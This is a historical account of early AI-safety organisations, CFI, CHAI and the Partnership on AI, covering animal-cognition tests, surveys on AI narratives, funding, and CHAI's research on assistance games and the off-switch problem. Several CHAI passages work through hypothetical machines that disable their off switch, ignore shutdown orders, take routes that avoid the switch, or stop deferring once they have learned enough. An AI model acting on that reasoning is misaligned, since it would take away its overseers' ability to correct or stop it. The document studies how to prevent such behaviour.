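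Most AI tests of the time were existing games, such as Go or StarCraft. A program can become superhuman at a game without anyone learning which abilities it has. Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem, because a rat that finds food in a maze may remember the route or may smell the food. They hide food so that, as far as possible, an animal can reach it only by using the ability being tested. They also remove other clues and vary the layout, and often count only the animal's first attempt.

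In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), Crosby, Beyret and colleagues rebuilt such experiments in a simulated arena with gravity, collisions and friction. The machine controls a small body that can turn and move forwards or backwards, and it sees the arena only as pixels. Coloured spheres stand in for food. Yellow and green spheres both add points, but a green one also ends the test. The machine passes if its final score is above a threshold, which usually requires collecting as much food as possible before time runs out.

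An experimenter may test whether an animal can wait for a better reward by putting food in front of it and slowly adding more. In the arena's version, a green sphere is within easy reach while a yellow one rolls slowly towards the machine. If the machine takes the green sphere at once, the test ends and it loses the yellow one. The designers force a choice between two portions by starting the machine on a raised platform that it can leave but cannot climb back onto. In one test of self-control, food sits in a transparent cylinder open only at the ends, so the machine has to move away from food it can see to reach it.

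Crosby and colleagues built 300 tasks with three variants each, 900 in all, for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. Sixty teams had four months to train a program. They could build any practice arenas from the objects used in the tests, but the tests were secret. Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that steers towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven of the twelve categories. The averages cover only entries that beat the simple program overall.

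| Category | What the machine must do | Simple program | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | Predict where food will fall or rest | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Detours | Go around a barrier | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
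| Object permanence | Look for food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Tool use | Move objects to get at food | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

Training helped with detours and hidden food, but the best entries were still a long way from solving these problems. Chicks a few days old can keep track of an object that goes out of sight. In the gravity tests, the average entry did worse than the simple program. Many teams had trained their programs with food on the ground, and the programs failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, gave his program a small reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps. The reward helped in some tests, but the program did not need to understand what a ramp is for.

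To check whether the simulation was just awkward to use, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition programs on 40 of the tasks. After a two-minute video and some practice rounds, the children earned an average of 61 percent of the available points, compared with 34 percent for the programs. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in the open and choosing between visible rewards, but the children were significantly better at all eight harder levels. Children also found tool use difficult, although every task was solved by at least six of them.

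Changing the colour of the walls and floor altered the programs' scores on an easy task, which Voudouris and colleagues took as a sign that the programs relied on superficial cues. The size of the children's lead is less certain. The children had twice as long per task as the programs, and only 59 of the 107 who provided any data finished, so the sample may favour children who were good at such games. Even so, the experiment supports Brooks's low estimate of what machines understood.

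It is less clear how this work bears on long-term concerns. Crosby and colleagues considered animal-like common sense a natural stepping stone towards human-like intelligence, but AI did not develop in that order. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three large language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models moved by writing short commands and received one picture after each set. They passed some of the easiest tests and almost none of the hardest, and the children outperformed them at every level. The controls partly explain the low scores, since a model that turned right round could miss food beside it. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores apply only to models from 2024.

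Models that could hardly find food behind a wall in Animal-AI were already writing software and solving mathematical problems. A low score on the tests is therefore weak evidence that a system is too limited to be dangerous. The tests may be more useful for showing how uneven a system's abilities are. The programme also moved in this direction, beginning a two-year project in 2021 to measure the abilities of AI systems, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

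### Stories about AI

CFI's other prominent early project was about how people imagine AI. The centre ran it with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The reasoning was that people had told stories about intelligent machines long before anyone could build them, and that these stories would influence research, regulation and public opinion.

After a series of workshops, the partners published a review in December 2018. They asked why machines in Western stories are so often killers like the Terminator, while those in Japanese stories are more often friends or helpers, like the robot cat Doraemon. They also criticised the sexualised female robots of films such as *Ex Machina* and the narrow range of people who tell these stories. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), more varied portrayals were needed to secure public confidence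 in the technology.

Stephen Cave, the philosopher who ran CFI day to day, and his colleague Kanta Dihal sorted Western stories about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. In one pair, people hope that machines will do their work but fear that nobody will need them any more. With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they then tested how widely the British public shared these hopes and fears. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people from a market research panel, weighted to match the British population. The 85 percent who had heard of AI then saw all eight scenarios in random order, not labelled as hopes or fears, and said whether they had come across each one, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concern to excitement, and "excited" means 8 to 10. "Likely" means 8 to 10 on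 a similar scale.

| Scenario | Heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Fear: AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Hope: AI strengthens the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
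| Fear: people come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Hope: AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Fear: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Two of the hopes, smarter weapons and the perfect friend, even worried more people than they excited. When asked to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, and 7.7 percent expressed anxiety unprompted. About 62 percent felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

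Cave and colleagues wrote that most respondents expected four of the scenarios to come true, but fewer than half expected any one of the four. The figures show only that more people thought these scenarios likely than unlikely. The wording was also flawed, as Cave and colleagues acknowledged. The scenario about replacement was supposed to concern work, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, so it overlapped with the one about preferring AI company. The survey is a rough measure of opinion on loss of control, because somebody could agree that computers will become "more powerful than us" while thinking only of computing power and expecting people to stay in charge.

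Cave and colleagues thought exaggerated fear was itself a danger because it might lead people to reject useful systems, such as those that improve medical diagnosis. They worried that the image of AI as a robot would draw attention to killer robots and away from the "real-world challenge of algorithmic bias". Horvitz and the first AI100 panel had worried about public fear in much the same way. But whether a fear is exaggerated depends on what machines will be able to do, which a survey cannot establish. Cave and colleagues accepted that experts disagreed widely about AI's potential. Their research can help explain why people picture the Terminator when they hear about AI risk, but it does not answer Russell's argument.

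### The growth of work on justice

The research on stories grew into a larger programme, AI: Narratives and Justice. In an undated description, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed two active projects: the one with the Royal Society and a worldwide version, which DeepMind and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded. Three more were in preparation: one on the history of AI, one on gender, and one called Decolonising AI, on how AI can worsen or reduce racial injustice. As evidence of the problem, the programme's researchers cited Google's image-labelling software, which had tagged some Black people as gorillas until Google removed the label. The gender project later drew on feminist, queer and postcolonial theory, an approach very different from the agenda that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had written in 2015.

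Several of CFI's original projects ended over the same years. Its archive of completed work includes projects on value alignment, horizon-scanning, and agents and persons, and three project leaders' terms ended in March 2020. A reader could see this as CFI changing sides in the 2015 debate, from long-term safety to present injustice.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The projects on autonomous weapons and democracy are in the same archive, so CFI did not close only its long-term work. It had also planned for the first phase to last three years. Its interest in justice was not new. According to CFI, the early project on science and values examined how scientific theories could serve "justice, welfare and equality" or help to normalise oppression. CFI also continued to study long-term questions in its programme on kinds of intelligence and in AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme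 Ó hÉigeartaigh directed. Some CFI researchers argued in print that the near-term and long-term agendas belonged together.

CFI therefore broadened its work more than it replaced it, but most of the identifiable new projects were about ethics, culture and justice. The size of the shift is uncertain because lists of projects do not show how many people worked on each or how much of the £10 million it received. The direction is clearer, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had put long-term safety at the core of the centre in 2015, and by 2021 it was the main focus of one of five programmes.

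## The Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016–2021

Stuart Russell, who led CFI's Berkeley group, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016, two months before CFI opened. CHAI concentrated on value alignment, while CFI funded work on many subjects. Russell already had a solution in mind, which was to build machines that serve people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are.

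### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy, which had added to Musk's money for the first FLI grants, gave the centre $5,555,550 over five years. The centre would probably not have been founded without this grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and its staff knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. He already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from FLI and $280,000 from DARPA, but he had allocated most of this or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy's staff decided not to wait for the result, because competition for those grants was fierce and a decision was months away.

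Open Philanthropy's staff wanted CHAI mainly for field-building. They expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and to help establish the subject as part of mainstream AI. They had been studying how philanthropists built earlier fields, and had found that the successful ones very commonly paid for new academic centres. Russell's partners included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, along with two computer scientists at Cornell and two at Michigan. Bart Selman, one of the two at Cornell, had co-chaired the Asilomar panel.

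The staff also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. Russell thought that with full funding he could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and later about $7 million a year. But the grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so the forecast depended on other donors as well as on the quality of the research.

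Open Philanthropy left many overdue forecasts unscored until the grant came up for renewal, and by March 2022 it had scored 743 of the 1,345 that were ready. CHAI's grant was renewed in January 2021, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for the grants. The renewal was worth $11,955,246 over five years (a figure updated in 2024), more than twice the original grant. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently thought well of CHAI by then, which fits the half of the forecast about reputation, but the renewal isn't evidence of what CHAI was spending in 2018.

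CHAI also began to attract people, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. It held its first annual workshop in May 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In March 2018 Andrew Critch, previously of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), became its first research scientist. A month later Rohin Shah made the Alignment Newsletter public. This weekly research digest had started as internal emails for CHAI.

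Smaller grants followed. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for CHAI to hire engineers, after professors and students said that more engineers could help it make more progress, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that worked with the centre. Open Philanthropy later gave the nonprofit another $705,000 for this collaboration. Daniel Dewey, who had drafted the 2015 research agenda with Russell and Tegmark, investigated that grant for Open Philanthropy. He also handled a second grant that helped Russell, $17,000 for a firm to publicise Russell's 2019 book, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*.

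### Robots in the kitchen

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Its staff thought Russell was more focused on those risks than any comparably senior academic in mainstream AI. Russell told FLI that the centre was a serious attempt at what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

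The LA Times' *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) illustrated the center's launch with a Berkeley robot working out how to do laundry, and said that the overthrow of humanity "appears nowhere on the horizon".

Russell supplied some of the household examples himself. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he imagined a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it does not know that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The cat soon appeared in a headline, which CHAI lists among its earliest news. But the Scientific American article also describes a robot that, when told to fetch coffee, disables its own off switch and may even kill anyone who could interfere.

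Russell again combined everyday and catastrophic examples in a radio interview that September, Science Friday's *Making the Most of A.I.'s Potential* (2016). A digital assistant told to book the closest hotel might choose a presidential suite at $2,000 a night over a $115 room down the road. A machine told to end hunger might do so by killing everyone. Russell put these on a "spectrum" because in both cases someone has given a machine an objective that leaves out most of what people care about.

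Peter Stone, who had chaired the first AI100 panel, was on the same programme. He repeated the panel's view that general-purpose machines were not close, but called CHAI very timely because the designers of self-driving cars would have to program moral choices that drivers had never had to make explicitly. A researcher could therefore support CHAI for near-term reasons alone.

The household examples were fair illustrations of value alignment, but they left out the funder's main worry. Russell expected commercial pressure to help, since one robot that cooked a cat would put the whole industry out of business. That pressure works for mistakes that customers can see and survive. It helps much less against a machine that prevents people from correcting it, and CHAI's best-known early research was about that case.

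### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which the 2015 agenda had recommended. In this approach, a machine works out what reward function, or way of scoring outcomes, would explain someone's behaviour. For example, a robot that sees a person make coffee every morning could infer that the person likes coffee.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment. The first is that a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function as its own would want to drink coffee itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the standard method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were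 watching. This is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

They therefore described the situation as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. A parameter, θ, represents the person's preferences. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ, but only the person knows the actual value. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because both receive more reward when the person teaches the robot about θ and the robot learns it, nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

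In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Somebody working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that started with no idea of the person's tastes would take two paperclips as a sign of a fairly strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gains 3.2 later by giving up 0.04 at the start.

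Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task. An expert who went straight to the best place on a map taught the robot little beyond where that place was, while a demonstrator who visited both good places gave it a better idea of the whole map.

Assistance games are hard to solve. The Berkeley group proved that each one is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the solver still had to consider every plan that gives the person an action for each value of θ, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of values. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. The method also works when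 the person is not perfectly rational. In the larger games that could now be solved, the simulated people again chose to teach, and the robots got more reward by interpreting their actions as teaching.

### The Off-Switch Game

One goal of the 2015 agenda was to design machines with no reason to resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that, under certain conditions, a machine that is uncertain about θ has no such reason. In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch or bypassing human oversight in any other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

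Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which, but the robot does not. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a person who errs a quarter of the time | 7.5 | −5 | 5 |

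A rational person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than acting at once, because the person prevents a loss of 20 one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning applies to any free information, since a decision-maker can ignore it if it changes nothing and gains if it does.

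The result depends on the person having a reason to press the switch. If lightning shut the robot down half the time regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth only 2 in this example, and acting would be better.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e. Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot stops deferring once e is greater than 1/3.

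Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. They also let the robot's beliefs about the action's value, U, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring, Δ, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

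A confident robot with an unreliable supervisor therefore has reason to ignore the off switch. Sometimes this is right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

The same calculation looks less reassuring when the supervisor is a competent adult. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Russell's book in which a digital assistant may book an expensive hotel for a traveller. In one version, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because the traveller rejects the one booking in ten that would be a mistake. If more than about 1.2 percent of the traveller's answers are wrong or misheard, the assistant does better not to ask.

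Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also concluded that an overconfident robot would be difficult to correct.

### Errors in the machine's model

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly from a correct description of the problem. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, examines what happens when that description is incomplete. They found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the person cares about. If the model includes irrelevant things, the robot is more obedient. Designers who want to err on the side of obedience should therefore give the robot a richer model.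 The four still did not want blind obedience. A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but they argued that in the long term a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that follows every order.

Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, objected that people need an off switch most when the model is wrong. His paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example with a programming error. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. One machine in ten has a plus in its code where there should be a minus, so it scores the bad outcome as +54. The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person's preferences. The bad outcome therefore occurs in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by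 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the person loses on average by using the machine.

Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The machine is certain that continuing is best, so it treats the order to shut down as a mistake. Carey then tried several fixes.

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Negative |
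| Always obeys a shutdown order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Always obeys, but can take a route on which nobody can give the order | Takes that route | Negative |
| Also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the working machine | 0 |
| Gets the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on, and loses a little by avoiding the switch | Shuts down | Positive |
| Gets the same reward either way, and gains a little by avoiding the switch | Avoids the switch | Negative |

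In the last two rows, the person's safety depends on whether avoiding the switch happens to have a downside for the machine. Carey thought avoiding it might just as easily benefit the machine slightly, for example because the machine could use the switch's parts for something else.

Milli and colleagues had proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot follows the person's orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replied that the check can fail too. If the person always chooses the better of two actions, a robot that records both as the same action will predict the person perfectly, pass the check, and then perform the worse one.

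This conclusion seems right. The Berkeley theorem covers a machine that accounts for its own uncertainty about people's preferences, but not mistakes that the designers made without noticing, which are a large part of why people want an off switch. Carey did not reject assistance games, though. He proposed adding a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and thought that designers could probably describe a suitable system within the Berkeley framework.

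Other researchers took the objection seriously. The survey *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted a debate over whether the behaviour was a feature or a bug. A research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), accepted that a machine could resist correction if its uncertainty was badly specified, and suggested experimenting with other mechanisms.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later pointed to the same conclusion. It proves that maximising a single running total of reward cannot guarantee all the standard conditions for corrigibility across a class of problems in which the machine can be shut down and can also tamper with its own reward. It proposes instead keeping several separate scores in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after it has satisfied the scores for safety.

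### A machine that has finished learning

The second major objection applies even if the code has no bugs. A machine defers because the person has information it lacks, and this reason disappears once the machine has learned everything it can. In the example with the table, suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out whether the action is good without any loss of value, and only then decide. This would be worth 8, as much as deferring to a perfectly rational person and more than deferring to anybody who makes mistakes.

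Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this at the end of their 2016 paper. They called it an important limitation that the person's decision was the robot's only source of information, and wrote that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then choose.

MIRI's researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The fullest public exchange about it is in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), where Russell and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied to a blogger's explanation. In the blogger's example, a machine has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and runs for the switch. The machine now knows that blue paperclips are wrong, but not which of the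 other two is right. People know what they want, so letting them switch it off may produce a better result than guessing. But an even better option for the machine is to resist shutdown, keep studying people until it knows the answer, and then make the red paperclips or yellow staples itself. This would be a disaster if people wanted neither.

Russell's main reply was that the example assumes the disaster, because the machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero at the start, which they should never do. With a broad enough range of possibilities, a machine that remained unsure would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. People might object even to the observing, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so the original argument for deferring applies unless the machine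 is certain that they will not object. Russell added that a machine whose idea of human values was wrong by 0.1 percent would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop asking once it expected further evidence not to be worth the effort of getting, even if it was still uncertain. It could also predict that it would reach this point, which would give it a reason to protect itself in the meantime. He thought that any rule for learning values that people currently know how to write down would end up very far from what they really value, by much more than 0.1 percent. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to switch off, but it would not ensure that people could switch the machine off if they had made a mistake in the rule.

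They disagreed mainly about whether a machine could form a wrong picture of human values that no evidence would correct. If the machine's picture will become accurate, it does little harm when it stops deferring to people. If not, its initial uncertainty only delays the conflict. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of whether uncertainty can replace a working off switch, because uncertainty fails in the same circumstances as the learning it is supposed to protect people from. Uncertainty can still be useful, because a machine that asks before acting while it is learning gives people more chances to discover a mistake than one that starts out certain.

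Neth found further gaps. An agent especially averse to bad outcomes may rationally avoid information that could mislead it, so it may not want to ask. No practical computer can reason perfectly from new evidence in complicated cases, so a machine that allows for its own reasoning errors may sometimes prefer not to learn.

Another, more practical problem was that developers produce most modern AI systems by adjusting a neural network until it performs well, and nobody knows how to insert explicit beliefs about human preferences into one. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly, like DeepMind's game-playing programs, which included a conventional search. Yudkowsky accepted this for games with clear goals and known rules. He doubted it would extend to goals in the outside world, where a programmer can specify what a webcam should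 show but not what should really be in front of it.

### *Human Compatible* and recommender systems

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell presented the programme to general readers and argued against giving machines fixed objectives. The 2015 agenda had noted that nobody can write down everything people care about, and according to Quanta Magazine, Russell thinks nobody could give each item the right weight either. His alternative has three principles, which he had set out in his 2016 article. A machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should be uncertain at first what these are, and it should learn about them from the choices people make. In a passage that Neth quotes, Russell called the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control".

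He did not think the third principle would be easy to apply. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their choices do not always reflect what they value. They also disagree with one another, and an assistant that protects one professor's time too strictly will prevent students from getting their forms signed.

The book also applies the argument to recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. A company may reward such a program for engagement, such as clicks. The program can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell worries that the reward gives the program an incentive to change tastes, even if nobody at the company intends this. If showing certain posts in a certain order makes users easier to please, a program that keeps whatever earns the most clicks will tend to show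 those posts in that order.

This near-term concern has the same cause as Russell's long-term one. The designers chose an objective that was easy to measure and left out something people cared about, and a machine with very little understanding of people could still affect them. The example therefore shows what the two concerns have in common better than the cat example does. But it is an argument about incentives, and experiments are needed to determine how much recommender systems have actually changed people's tastes.

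Assistance games do not provide a ready solution. In the 2016 version, θ stays the same throughout the game, so the robot cannot change the person's preferences, although real preferences do change. If designers told a machine to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with, it would have a reason to give them preferences that were easy to satisfy, much as the recommender does. Neth points out that an off switch would not solve this problem, and a user who has come to enjoy the feed is unlikely to press one.

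### Autonomous weapons

Russell's other long campaign was against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Better value alignment could not prevent this harm, because a weapon that kills exactly the people its owner wants dead is perfectly aligned with its owner. Russell had written in 2016 that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should neither help nor imitate them, but an assistance game with a single person has no way to exclude such a person. He therefore sought a remedy in international law.

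In July 2015, six months after the letter on research priorities, FLI published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell signed it and became one of the best-known advocates of a ban. In November 2017 he and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill selected politicians and students. Campaigners showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Russell's main argument was that an army needs many soldiers to fire many rifles, but a few people could launch thousands or even millions of weapons that find their own targets. He argued that these would be weapons of mass destruction, and much cheaper than nuclear ones.

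Russell pursued his work on autonomous weapons alongside his work on loss of control. The speaker profile for his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, lists autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI as his current concerns. In February 2020 he gave a lecture in New York called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" and discussed both subjects in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020). In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures and devoted one of the four to AI in warfare.

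Some of his colleagues considered weapons the more pressing danger. In *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, Carmichael asked Selman at CHAI's launch for the most likely doomsday scenario. Selman described an arms race in autonomous weapons between hostile countries and called it the most concrete risk he saw. He hoped that governments would treat these weapons like biological weapons, which countries had agreed not to develop on a large scale because everybody would be worse off.

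Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but by the end of 2021 the countries involved had not agreed to begin negotiating a treaty.

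## The Partnership on AI, 2016–2021

PAI was created by companies that were building AI, whereas AI100, CFI and CHAI all belonged to universities. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016, a month after CHAI's launch. Google's London laboratory, DeepMind, also took part. Research scientists at the companies had been talking to one another for about a year, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), and in 2016 they began to discuss a joint nonprofit. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had started AI100 two years earlier, became co-chair with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman.

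### Why the companies set it up

In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that AI's potential depended on public engagement and ethical discussion as well as good algorithms, and that he hoped to break down barriers between rival research teams. Horvitz gave a more specific reason in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said that a company with slightly better algorithms got a lot more attention, which drove the whole industry to work faster, while research on the social effects had fallen behind.

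The companies also wanted people to trust them. Ralf Herbrich, who represented Amazon, said that the partnership would "improve customer trust", and Facebook's Yann LeCun spoke of people's trust in industry researchers. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, concluded that the founders wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears. Parloff considered the fear of losing jobs rational, and the fear of runaway machines irrational or at least premature. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a Stanford student, had analysed thirty years of New York Times articles about AI and found that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control had all increased in recent years.

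People on both sides of the 2015 debate welcomed PAI. Oren Etzioni looked forward to joining, and Nick Bostrom found it encouraging that the industry was taking the initiative. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), published on FLI's website, presented PAI as a safety project. The founders it quoted talked about best practices, public understanding and sharing AI's benefits, and none mentioned machines escaping human control.

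### Company money and a divided board

The five companies promised to fund PAI for several years but did not disclose the amounts. For-profit members pay dues, and foundations add grants, according to PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Horvitz wanted the organisation to be "fiercely independent", so the founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and five for people from universities and nonprofits. They also said PAI did not intend to lobby governments.

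Apple joined in January 2017, represented by Tom Gruber, who worked on its voice assistant, Siri. PAI named six outside directors at the same time, which made a board of twelve. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted the list:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, an AI laboratory that was then a nonprofit
- Subbarao Kambhampati of AAAI
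- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute

Neither half of the board could outvote the other. The division did not fully separate AI developers from outsiders, because OpenAI was also building advanced AI. Companies may also have had more influence than their votes gave them, because the organisation relied on their dues.

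Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser, became PAI's first executive director in October 2017. The Chinese company Baidu joined a year later. By October 2020 PAI had more than 100 members, and over half were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

### The eight tenets

Members promise to try to uphold eight principles, which PAI published as its *Tenets*. The table summarises them and quotes the wording that comes closest to addressing loss of control.

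| Tenet | What members undertake | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | None |
| 2 | Educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions | None |
| 3 | Support open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications | Broad enough to include it |
| 4 | Make AI research accountable to a broad range of people | Concerns control over researchers, not machines |
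| 5 | Include businesses, so that members understand the concerns of each industry | None |
| 6 | Protect privacy and security, respect everyone affected, keep researchers socially responsible, make AI reliable, and oppose uses that violate human rights or international conventions | The closest: AI that is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints", along with "safeguards and technologies that do no harm" |
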